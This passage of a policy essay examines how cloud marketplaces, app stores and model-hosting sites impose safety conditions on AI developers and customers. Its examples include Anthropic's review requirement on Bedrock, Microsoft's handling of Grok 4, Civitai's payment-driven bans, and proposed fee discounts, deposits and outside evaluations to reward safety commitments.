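Anthropic sells its Claude models itself on Bedrock. Its customer contract, published in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allows customers to use Claude only in countries that Anthropic supports and only as its usage policy permits. Customers must also answer reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking these rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon can do the same and can also suspend customers who don't reply to its questions. In a separate policy,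 AWS (2025) forbids customers to use any AI model it provides for intentional disinformation or for sexual images of people who haven't consented.

Foundry works in a similar way. Under the model terms Microsoft publishes, xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs can each enforce their own rules directly against Microsoft's customers. Meta bans military uses of its Llama models. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, goes further by requiring customers to either filter out unlawful content or review images before distributing them. Customers must also watch for abuse by their own users and immediately cut off any user they know to be breaking the rules.

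These safety conditions apply to the companies that build on the model. The published terms don't commit Black Forest Labs to testing the model. A developer's terms can also hinder testing by others. Mistral, a French AI developer, forbids "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of the models it offers through Foundry, while Microsoft tells customers to carry out their own safety evaluations. A customer that tried to break Mistral's safeguards, which is a normal part of such an evaluation, might breach its contract.

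Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly. All others, which Microsoft says make up the vast majority of the catalogue, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These include models from Hugging Face and Anthropic's models, which are among the most capable in the world. Apple, by contrast, reviews every app.

The strictest safety condition on Bedrock came from an AI developer, and part of it applied to Amazon. When Amazon began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review of their prompts and the model's answers. Customers had to let Amazon share this data with Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and answers for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside Amazon's systems.

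Amazon has since taken over the review. AWS's *Data retention* says that some AI developers require Amazon to conduct human review "as a condition of access to their models". Amazon keeps the material for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic. Software scans all of it for abuse, and Amazon's staff may read what the software flags. Customers who refuse can't use Fable 5 or its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, although some large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the flagged material.

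According to AWS, Anthropic attaches rules of this kind to its most capable models wherever it offers them, so a customer can't avoid them by switching clouds. Here, unlike in an app store, the seller (Anthropic) imposed a condition on the store (Amazon), which presumably accepted because it wanted to sell the model.

| Who sets the condition | Who has to meet it | Example | In public documents |
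|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Customer | Black Forest Labs requires filters or review of images | Common |
| Cloud company | Customer | Amazon forbids intentional disinformation | Common |
| AI developer | Cloud company | Anthropic requires Amazon to review use of Fable 5 | Rare and recent |
| Cloud company | AI developer | Microsoft delays a full launch of Grok 4 | Rare |

The contracts between clouds and AI developers are mostly private, so the last row may be less rare than it looks.

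### What Microsoft did about Grok

Microsoft began listing xAI's Grok models in May 2025 with Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. It billed customers for them itself, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*. The listing put Grok among the models that Microsoft evaluates.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI released Grok 4 soon afterwards. Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their faults, tested the new model. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), citing a story in The Verge, reports that the results were "ugly". Microsoft therefore offered Grok 4 to selected customers in a private preview on Azure instead of launching it fully. Earlier that year, it had rushed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek onto the same platform.

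The full launch followed in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* said the two companies had spent the past month working on "responsible design", the model had gone through safety tests, and a content filter would be on by default. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported that the model was available worldwide, "seemingly with no restrictions".

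Grok 4 still did badly in Microsoft's tests. In its listing, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warns that the model is "less aligned" than the others it evaluates and sells directly. Grok 4 is more likely to produce harmful content and does worse against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft tells customers to add safety instructions and filters and to run their own tests, since Microsoft's filter may not catch every kind of harm.

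Microsoft delayed Grok 4, put a filter around it, and then sold it with a warning. This is a reasonable way to treat business customers, who can add their own protections, and the warning is blunter than anything Apple shows beside an app. But Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a minimum score that the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it met a standard or Microsoft simply decided it had waited long enough. It's also unclear whether xAI changed the model during the delay, though xAI did change the Grok app when Apple threatened to remove it a few months later.

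### Ranking models by safety

A platform can also try to steer customers towards safer models while still selling the rest. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Sarah Bird, told the Financial Times that the company would add safety to a leaderboard that already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, which relays the story, says observers expected the leaderboard to influence what customers bought. If it did, AI developers would have a commercial reason to improve their safety scores.

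Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, describes the method. Microsoft gives each model requests from HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for things like help with hacking or chemical weapons. It then calculates

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

If a model complies with 12 of 200 requests, its rate is 6%, and models with lower rates rank higher. A second chart plots safety against quality, so a customer can look for the highest-quality model above a chosen level of safety.

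The name "attack success rate" is misleading, because Microsoft's published method is to send the models plain requests, with "no attack strategies" and with its own content filters off. A model that gives in to a simple trick, which people who want malware will try, would still score well if it refused the plain request.

One of Microsoft's other safety-related rankings scores how much a model knows about subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and treats more knowledge as worse. This is useful, but it penalises an expert model even if it would refuse to help an attacker. Another ranking tests whether a model can recognise hateful text, which doesn't measure whether it will write any.

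Microsoft admits that its benchmarks could overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. It also gives priority in the leaderboards to models it sells directly, so the ranking isn't a neutral survey of the market. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the ranking has changed what customers buy. Still, it costs Microsoft little, and a version that used serious attacks and hidden questions could give AI developers a real incentive to make their models safer.

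### Why a model file is hard to judge

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face have a harder job, because outsiders upload huge numbers of models and customers can download the files. An operator also can't judge a model file by inspecting it, as Gorwa and Veale explain.

A model can contain material nobody can see. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open model from the early 2020s, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also produce things that were never in the data, such as a profile of a private person drawn from several sources or a fake recording of someone's voice. The operator often can't see the training data, and even full access wouldn't reveal everything the model could produce from it.

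The same image generator can make an advertisement or a fake nude of a classmate, and its weights don't show which use was intended. The platform operator has to run the model to learn what it does, and then faces the same problem as an app reviewer testing a chatbot.

According to Gorwa and Veale, an operator can judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what they are likely to do with it. Intention is the easiest to check, usually from the model's name and description, but also the easiest to hide. In 2023, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, promised human review of new images from models marked as showing a real person or a minor. But the review seemed to depend on the uploader choosing to add the label, which someone making abusive images had no reason to do. Checking actual use requires monitoring activity outside the site, and predicting use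 takes expertise that a small company may not have.

In 2021, Hugging Face's terms did little more than reserve the right to remove anything at its sole discretion. By mid-2023 it had a long list of banned content and said it would consider a model's origin, how its makers had handled it and how people had used it. It also lets uploaders ask users to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model. Hugging Face didn't verify those details, though, and Gorwa and Veale suggest the step may be mere "friction theatre". Meta used a list of approved email addresses to control who could get Llama 2.

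Hugging Face also enforces conditions that uploaders write. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the licence of one of the model's components banned political activities. Hugging Face later said the removal request had come from the rights holder. The model may have been harmless satire, but a platform that enforces uploaders' conditions ends up acting on their reasons for setting them.

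### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai's 2023 rules banned sexual images of real people, but the site still hosted many models that reproduced the faces of celebrities and others, which users could combine with the site's models for making pornography. The news site 404 Media reported on this repeatedly from 2023. Civitai made far bigger changes in the spring of 2025, when payment companies pressured it.

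Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped people earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payment processor left despite these changes. On 20 May, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, and an update to its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) said that the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning".

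That week Civitai banned all models designed to produce the likeness of real people. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. It also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

Many users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art. According to 404 Media (2025), by July Tensor.Art was restricting depictions of real celebrities too, again because of payment companies. Both sites needed to take payments, and a condition is much harder to avoid when it comes from a supplier that competing platforms share.

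The payment processor met both tests of leverage described earlier, since Civitai had a lot to lose and the processor could presumably do without one small, controversial client. The final rule was also fairly easy to apply, because a moderator can usually tell whether a model is meant to reproduce a real person.

But payment companies were protecting themselves from legal trouble and bad publicity, and they pushed out some lawful adult material as well. They have no obvious reason to care whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Civitai also found a way to keep much of its old business. In October 2025, it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site that accepts card payments and carries no adult content, while promising that the main site "stays freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025).

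### OpenAI's app stores and the checks on customers

OpenAI has twice built something like an app store on top of its own models. The GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, offered customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make by writing instructions and adding files. Gorwa and Veale left it out of their study because nobody could upload a model to it. OpenAI promised to pay American builders according to how much people used their creations, which would have meant sharing its own revenue instead of taking a commission. It tested payments with a small group that spring but does not seem to have launched a general programme.

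The second store lets outside companies offer services inside ChatGPT. OpenAI began accepting app submissions on 17 December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now calls the apps plugins and lists them in a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set admission rules similar to Apple's. Developers must verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and, if the plugin needs a login, give reviewers a working test account. The plugin must be suitable for users as young as 13. OpenAI can remove a plugin after approving it.

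Some of the rules are specific to AI. A plugin may not contain text that steers the model into choosing it over a rival, or hidden instructions to ignore safeguards. It must also present each operation separately, so reviewers can see everything it can do. That should help with products that reveal new features after approval, though a plugin's maker may still be able to change what happens on its own servers.

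OpenAI does not state a commission on plugin sales. Plugins may sell only physical goods, normally through the seller's own website, and may not sell subscriptions or other digital products. *Build with the Apps SDK* says details about making money will follow. The guidelines also forbid plugin makers from charging ChatGPT users extra, a mild version of the price-parity clauses Peitz describes. OpenAI rewards useful and popular plugins with better placement, so it can set conditions without taking a share of sales, as Google does when it verifies Android developers. However, these conditions apply to products built around OpenAI's models and put no pressure on an AI developer.

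AI developers have also tightened checks on their direct customers. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from some organisations for API access to its most advanced models. That September, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is majority-owned by businesses from countries Anthropic doesn't support, such as China. These checks resemble the know-your-customer rules proposed for cloud providers. They help keep certain people from using a model but don't make it safer when others use it.

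### What removal can and can't undo

When a company runs a model on its own machines or a trusted cloud provider's, every request has to pass through those machines. If the company stops answering requests, everyone loses access at once. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 because its customers had never held a copy of the model.

A person who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it, even without an internet connection. A hosting site that deletes its copy can only prevent further downloads from that site. Hugging Face can't disable a model on its users' computers the way Apple can disable malware on an iPhone.

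Users also prepare for removals. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. In 2024 Civitai began selling Vault, a storage service that let customers keep access to models after the site deleted them. Even the 2025 ban gave uploaders a short time to access their models.

DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photos of women into fake nudes, shows how little removing software after its release can achieve. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people reverse-engineered it and put copies on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub removed them, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in the autumn of 2023.

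Removing a model from a cloud marketplace may achieve little if its weights are public. AWS sells access to one of Alibaba's Qwen models with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and anyone can download the same model from Hugging Face. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 470 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six could just hold it, and compressed versions need fewer. If Amazon dropped the model, a business could still rent a few chips, perhaps from Amazon itself, and run it. Amazon usually wouldn't know what the chips were running.

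Removal still has some effect because it takes away the search listing and the one-click demonstration, which many casual users depend on. It matters more for very large models, which most people lack the hardware to run at home (six H100s, for example), than for the small image models on Civitai, many of which run on a gaming computer. But when a model's weights are public, a platform can do the most before anyone downloads them.

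## Could fees or contract terms reward safety commitments?

Removing a model often comes too late, so a platform owner may do better to reward good conduct in advance. Apple and Google already charge app developers less if they meet certain conditions, and card networks charge more when businesses break their security rules.

### Discounts in the app stores

A mini app is a small program, often a game, that runs inside a larger app called the host. Since November 2025, Apple's *Mini Apps Partner Program* has let hosts keep 85% of qualifying mini app sales, with Apple taking 15% instead of its standard 30%.

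In return, the host must use Apple's age-range tool, which helps an app show people material suitable for their age. The host must also ensure every mini app follows Apple's rules, and give Apple a list of the mini apps to approve. Apple then reviews the host app. The discount applies only to mini apps from companies the host doesn't control, so Apple is in effect paying the host to police other companies' software.

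The remaining conditions mostly help Apple's business. The host must sell through Apple's payment system, tell Apple what each purchase was, and send it information when a customer asks for a refund. MacRumors' *Apple Announces App Store Mini Apps Partner Program* connects the programme to a deal that lets Apple collect commission on mini apps in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. If that is right, the discount may have brought Apple money it wasn't collecting before.

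Google's version is the Apps Experience Program (AEP), which gives the five-point discount mentioned earlier. It opened on 30 September 2026 in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia. As one condition of the program, Google's *AEP guideline* on signing in requires apps with user accounts to offer a method that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites. An app can use a passkey, which replaces the password with a key stored on the user's device, or an approved service such as Sign in with Apple. Google can test whether a passkey works, so this is a yes-or-no rule of the kind app stores enforce well.

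Google's *AEP guidelines overview* also limits crashes and freezes, but most of its requirements make Android more attractive or support Google's other products. Apps must work on watches, televisions and cars where that makes sense, show their content in Google's recommendations, and let AI agents such as Gemini operate their main features.

Another rule protects Google from competition. Google's *AEP guideline* on new titles requires an app to launch on Android at the same time as on comparable rival devices, or it loses the discount for six months. Developers get a grace period of 15 days, or up to 30 if Google caused the delay. The rule doesn't apply in the European Economic Area.

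Google's *Set the new standard for user experience* explains that an app must meet every guideline that applies to it to get the lower rate. An app with excellent security is therefore still charged the full rate if it comes out first on the iPhone. Google checks apps partly by software and partly by hand, and the lower rate starts only after an app has passed, according to Google's *Apps Experience Program*. Google can change the guidelines if it gives reasonable notice. Google's older *Play Media Experience Program* works similarly, charging large video, audio and book apps 15% or less if they build in certain Google products.

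Google announced the AEP together with its general fee cuts and the end of its worldwide disputes with Epic. It was lowering its fees anyway, and made part of the cut conditional. A general fee cut is probably the cheapest time for any platform owner to start rewarding conduct, because app developers compare the conditional rate with the old, higher one.

### Charges in the card networks

Card networks have much more experience than app stores in using financial incentives to improve security. Visa, Mastercard and others require anyone who handles card data to follow PCI DSS, a common standard written by an industry council. The networks enforce it mostly through acquiring banks, which process card payments for merchants.

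The amount of checking depends on the merchant's size. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires a full assessment every year for merchants that take more than six million payments on Mastercard's cards. Either an approved outsider or a certified member of the merchant's staff can carry it out. Merchants with one to six million payments fill in a questionnaire, which an assessor must sometimes validate. Smaller merchants must follow the standard but don't normally have to prove to Mastercard that they do. After a breach, Mastercard may move a merchant of any size into the strictest group.

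For larger merchants, a first violation in a calendar year can cost up to $25,000 and a fourth up to $200,000. Mastercard can also have the merchant cut off. The networks bill the bank, and Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* forbids the bank to describe the bill as a Visa charge on the merchant.

The networks offer rewards too. Both excuse merchants from proving compliance every year if most of their payments go through chip terminals or similarly secure technology. Mastercard also requires merchants to have had no known breach in the past three years and to rehearse their response to one annually. Merchants save time and assessors' fees rather than getting a lower rate. The networks benefit because they earn money when people use cards, and fraud discourages people from doing so.

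Compliance has been discouragingly low. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites Verizon's finding that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied in 2022, down from 43.4% in 2020. The figure for 2023 was 14.3%, though many organisations were then preparing for a new version of the standard. The card networks demand full compliance, but an organisation can fall short by missing one requirement, so the 2022 figure doesn't mean that two thirds of organisations had poor security.

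Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement. The acquiring bank is supposed to discipline the merchant, but the merchant is also its customer, and a strict bank may lose the account. The penalties are also tiny for a big company. By their figures, a company with Meta's revenue could pay at most $1.2 million a year, or about 0.0009% of sales.

They also argue that data laws with harsher penalties achieve more compliance, but their evidence for this is poor. For two of the three laws, they had no direct figures and estimated compliance from how few organisations had been punished. That method would show full compliance wherever a regulator never punished anyone. The point about banks doesn't depend on this comparison, and it applies directly to a cloud company whose biggest customers are the AI developers it would have to discipline.

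### When does compliance pay?

A developer that cares only about money will meet a condition if

(normal rate − reduced rate) × sales through the platform > cost of complying

"Sales" in the formula has to mean only the sales on which the programme lowers the rate. For example, an app might have $2 million a year in American sales through Google Play, none of it from subscriptions. Google charges 10% on the first $1 million whether or not the app has joined the programme, so the discount of five percentage points applies only to the second million and is worth $50,000. Applying the discount to all $2 million would give $100,000, which is twice the real saving.

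If the app's maker can add passkeys, watch support and the other features for $40,000, it gains $10,000 in the first year and more in later years, when it only has to maintain them. If the work costs $150,000, it needs three years to break even. An app saves nothing if it earns all its money from subscriptions or earns less than $1 million in total, so Google's discount reaches only big sellers. That would suit AI safety fairly well, since the labs with the most sales tend to have the most capable models.

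Anthropic made about $7.8 billion of sales through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. If the clouds lowered their resale share by one percentage point in return for a safety commitment, Anthropic would gain

0.01 × $7.8 billion = $78 million

in six months.

That would pay for a lot of testing. AI developers rarely publish what outside evaluations cost, but other figures allow a comparison. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton-led project, spent about $40,000 to put nine models through nine sets of tests, with more than 21,000 runs. These were routine tests of ability. Expert attempts to find dangerous behaviour cost much more because they take skilled people weeks. METR, a nonprofit that does this work, announced about $17 million in donations from one funding programme in 2024. One percentage point for six months is more than four times that amount.

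The reward also grows with the lab's revenue. Anthropic's total revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). If clouds supplied 47% of it, as they did over the whole year, one percentage point would have been worth about $5.5 million. A year later it was worth 14 times as much, while the cost of testing a model had probably risen far less.

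But acting on a bad test result can cost a lab far more than running the test. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $630 million a week. If it held back a new model that would have raised revenue by 10%, it would lose about $63 million a week, and the $78 million would cover roughly nine days. A discount of this size can easily pay a lab to run tests and share the results, but not to keep a lucrative model off the market for months.

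### Sales miss some of the danger

A fee discount on cloud sales rewards an AI developer only for those sales. Anthropic makes about half its sales elsewhere, but it would have to test a model before selling it anywhere. A lab that sells mainly through its own website and API would gain much less from the same discount. Google would gain nothing by giving itself a discount on Gemini in its own marketplace.

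The discount is also worth little to a lab with few sales. A young lab with $20 million in cloud sales would get $200,000 from one percentage point. It would need $500 million in sales for that discount to cover a $5 million programme of outside testing. Yet a lab can build a dangerous model before it has many customers, and a lab that gives away its weights may never have any. A flat payment towards the cost of testing would suit these labs better than a percentage discount.

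The formula leaves out everything that happens before the first sale, because the marketplace has not yet earned a commission it could discount. A thief could steal a model's weights during training. A lab could also use a model internally for months, for instance to write code or do research, before offering it to the public, and a model that behaves badly could do damage in that time.

A partial answer is to apply the condition to the whole company. Ball argues that rules for single models go out of date quickly because labs change their models almost every week, and proposes regulating the firm instead, including the models it keeps for its own use. Similarly, a cloud provider could give the discount only to labs that also follow agreed precautions during training and internal use. The condition would then cover early dangers, though the reward would still depend on sales.

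### Other ways to pay or punish

A big advantage of a discount is that it gives AI developers no reason to leave, since those that dislike the condition can pay the normal rate and be no worse off. This holds only if the normal rate stays where it was. If a cloud raises its resale share from 16% to 18% and then offers two points off for safety, it is effectively fining labs that don't meet the condition, and some will look for another cloud.

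The drawback is that a lab can choose to pay the normal rate and skip the precautions. That is acceptable for commitments where more is better, such as giving evaluators extra time. It makes no sense for minimum requirements, because no cloud provider should let a lab hide a serious incident by paying a fee one percentage point higher.

A deposit puts money at risk even if the lab has no sales. The lab gives, say, $100 million to a neutral third party, gets it back with interest if it keeps its commitments, and loses some or all of it after a breach. A lab with as much cash as Anthropic could easily afford this. A small lab might need a bank guarantee, like the letter of credit that Apple accepts from companies that want to run an app store. Forfeited money could fund independent testing. It shouldn't go to the cloud provider, which would then profit from finding breaches.

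Graded access to compute takes effect even earlier. A cloud provider could release chips to a lab in stages, much as Amazon releases its investment in Anthropic, but require safety evidence at each stage. This method covers training and internal use, and a lab that badly wants more chips will probably take it more seriously than a discount. But holding back chips also costs the provider money. At the $3,850 a month that SpaceX originally charged Anthropic for each chip, a provider with 10,000 idle chips would lose about $1.3 million a day. It can wait for the evidence more easily if it can rent the chips to someone else.

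Ball thinks compute controls are a poor way to govern AI within a country, because the aim there is not to keep chips from people. But Ball favours one trade suggested by other researchers, in which the government gives large data centres easier permits if they meet strict cybersecurity rules. Easier permits are valuable to a data centre's owner whatever its tenants sell. A cloud provider could offer a similar trade by giving labs that protect their weights well first access to its most secure facilities.

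Outright refusal should be the last resort. Mastercard combines charges that rise with each violation with the threat of termination, and an AI contract could similarly combine a discount to encourage extra testing, compute released in stages to make sure basic tests happen on time, and a deposit to discourage false reports. The cloud provider would then refuse service only to a lab that declined basic testing altogether or lied about a serious danger.

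### What existing rules already ask for

A cloud provider can copy its safety conditions from requirements that governments have already written, which many AI developers have to meet anyway.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed set of commitments. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

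The code asks makers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks, protect its weights and send a report to the EU's AI Office. It also asks for testing by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies have between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

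California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This covers part of the risk from internal use, which a discount on sales doesn't address.

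New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

A cloud would partly be paying labs to obey the law, and it should pay little for a copy of a report that a lab already has to write. But a contract could extend the same duties to labs below California's revenue threshold, or make the code's outside testing a firm commitment. It could also put more money at stake than the law does. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while one percentage point was worth $78 million to Anthropic in six months.

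### A draft contract

The table sketches a contract between a cloud marketplace and an AI developer, using outside testing as the condition. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft term | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or using it widely inside the company, the AI developer has independent experts test it for the severe risks in its safety framework | EU code for the testing, SB 53 for the threshold |
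| Evidence | The evaluator sends the cloud a signed summary of the version tested, the tests, the time and access allowed, and anything it could not examine | Card-security assessments |
| Checker | The cloud's contract names a list of approved evaluators, and a neutral body assigns one | Ball's licensed certifiers, in part |
| Consequence | The AI developer gets one point off the resale share. It loses this for six months if the evidence is over 15 days late, and loses its deposit if it knowingly submits a false report | Google's grace period and suspension |
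| Appeal | A panel of three outside experts decides within 30 days, while a third party holds the disputed money | The panel for OpenAI's AGI claims |

The condition refers to testing rather than requiring the model to be "safe", a word at least as vague as "AGI" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. A panel can decide whether a named evaluator tested a named version before a certain date much more easily than it can decide whether a model is safe.

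But a lab could satisfy that condition with a terrible result. The contract should therefore also require the lab to promise that if the model crosses a danger level set in the lab's own framework, the lab will add the protections the framework prescribes before release. The evaluator checks that those protections are in place. A lab could respond by weakening its framework, so the contract should fix the version in force at signing and let later versions add protections, but not remove them without the cloud provider's consent.

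The evidence has to come directly from the evaluator, because the lab could leave out unfavorable parts if it forwarded the evidence. The cloud provider doesn't need the full report, which may describe how to misuse the model or reveal the lab's trade secrets to a provider that makes a competing model.

If a lab loses its discount whenever it has an incident, it will want to keep incidents quiet. Visa has a better approach to data breaches. It may waive its charges if investigators find no sign that the merchant was breaking the rules at the time. A cloud provider could likewise let a lab keep its discount after an incident if the lab reported it promptly and had done the tests it promised, and penalize late or missing reports.

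The right to appeal mainly protects the lab. Apple judges appeals against its own app removals, but a lab that has built its business on a cloud provider's chips would be unwise to let that provider judge its appeals when the two also compete.

### Who could do the checking?

Government institutes know the most about some of the worst risks because they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements. But neither was set up to issue certificates, and the British institute has been careful not to declare any model safe. A company's contract with its cloud provider also shouldn't stall because an agency is short of staff or has changed its priorities. An institute could more usefully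 publish test methods for others to follow.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are a more natural choice. Their staff know how to test for deception, hacking ability and other dangerous behaviour, and the field can grow if someone pays for it. But they depend on the AI developer for access to the model. A lab can give them a week when they need a month, or withhold the model's reasoning. METR has avoided taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which protects its independence but limits how much it can do. A common fund could solve part of this problem. If cloud providers had put 0.1% of Anthropic's marketplace sales into one, it would have received $7.8 million in the first half of 2026.

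A cloud provider could start by having ordinary security auditors check how a lab protects its model weights. Mastercard lets banks meet its requirements through ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and many auditors already certify companies against it. The certificate mainly shows that a company manages its security in an orderly way, and it wouldn't prove that a lab could keep out a hostile state. A lab with very capable models should therefore also have outsiders try to break in.

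Ball's plan, the most fully worked out, would protect labs from some lawsuits if they volunteered to be certified. A government commission would license private certifiers, each of which would write standards and annually audit the labs that had chosen it. A certifier could withdraw a lab's certificate, which would end the protection. Even a certified lab would not be protected if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

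Labs that can choose their certifier have an incentive to pick the most lenient one. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission finds that a certifier has ignored violations and revokes its licence, every lab it certified loses its protection at once. This gives careful labs a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the penalty is harsh, and the commission may be more reluctant to use it the more labs a certifier has. If one body certified every leading lab, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits.

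Ball also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of certifiers' staff who come from the industry. A cloud provider could adopt all of these rules for its approved evaluators without waiting for a law. It would have to apply them to itself too, because a provider that owns a large stake in a lab, or trains a competing model, is a bad judge of that lab's compliance.

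### Paying for paperwork

Any scheme that pays for evidence of compliance gives people a reason to produce that evidence, whether or not they comply. Stripe's *PCI non-compliance fees* describes an extra monthly charge that a merchant pays until it submits proof that it complies with card security rules. A merchant that fills in the compliance form carelessly avoids the same charge as one that has fixed its security.

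The compliance formula assumes that a developer can earn the discount only by doing the work. To include cheating, let D be the value of the discount, C the cost of complying honestly, F the cost of producing convincing paperwork without doing the work, p the chance that the checker catches a cheat, and K any further penalty. An honest lab makes D − C. A cheat can expect (1 − p) × D − F − p × K. Honesty pays better if

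p × (D + K) > C − F

Suppose D is $78 million, honest compliance costs $40 million, fake paperwork costs $2 million, and a cheat who is caught loses only the discount. The left side is then p × 78 and the right side is 38, so the checker must catch at least 49% of cheats. If a cheat who is caught also loses a $100 million deposit, the required catch rate falls to about 21%. If honest compliance costs only $5 million, the required rate is 4% even without the deposit.

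A bigger discount makes honesty more attractive in this model because a cheat has more to lose. But it also gives more labs a reason to cheat. If p is low, a cloud provider that doubles its discount may mostly get more documents that look impressive but don't reflect real safety work. It would do better to spend some of the money on surprise checks and on evaluators with enough time to run their own tests.

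Honest labs can produce uninformative safety reports too. An evaluator may run every required test and still miss a danger that none of them covers. A lab may train its model to do well on known tests. Changing some of the tests without notice would help, as would paying evaluators a bonus for faults they find instead of a flat fee for a finished report. The cloud provider should also compare old reports with later incidents. If a lab's models keep causing harm described as unlikely in its reports, either the tests are poor or someone isn't telling the truth, and the discount should stop until an outside investigator finds out which.

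## When does a platform lose by enforcing safety?

A cloud company that catches an AI developer breaking a safety condition still has to decide whether to act. Enforcement costs the company money, and most of the benefit may go to people who have never been its customers.

### The platform owner's sum

A platform owner that cares only about money will enforce a condition when

s × H > M + C

H is the harm that enforcement is expected to prevent in a year (its probability times its size), and s is the share of that harm that falls on the platform owner as damages, fines, tighter regulation or lost customers. M is the profit margin the owner loses by enforcing, and C is the cost of checking.

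Suppose a marketplace makes $15 million a year from one risky model and would spend $1 million on checking it. Each year the model has a 1% chance of contributing to an accident that costs $10 billion, so the expected annual harm, H, is $100 million. If the marketplace would bear a share s of 5% of that harm, checking and dropping the model would save it $5 million in expected losses but cost it $16 million in lost revenue and checking, so it keeps the model. It would drop the model only if s were above 16%.

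The other 95% of the harm has no effect on the decision. A business whose data leaks because of a model can switch to another cloud provider, so the provider has a reason to prevent leaks. But a hospital attacked with malware that the model wrote probably isn't a customer, and may never learn which provider ran the model. Its losses affect the provider's decision only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes the provider pay for some of them. The incentive is even weaker for very large accidents, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

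The example also assumes that dropping the model removes the danger. If another marketplace lists the model, H is close to zero and the first marketplace has given up its margin for almost no benefit.

### Meta and the scam ads

Companies rarely let outsiders see how they weigh the revenue from violations against the likely penalties. Reuters obtained internal documents in which Meta did this for fraudulent advertising, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried "higher legal risk". A November 2024 document stated that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent.

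The $3.5 billion is revenue, so the lost margin would be smaller, but the gap is wide. Meta's safety staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, and the comparison doesn't include the victims' losses.

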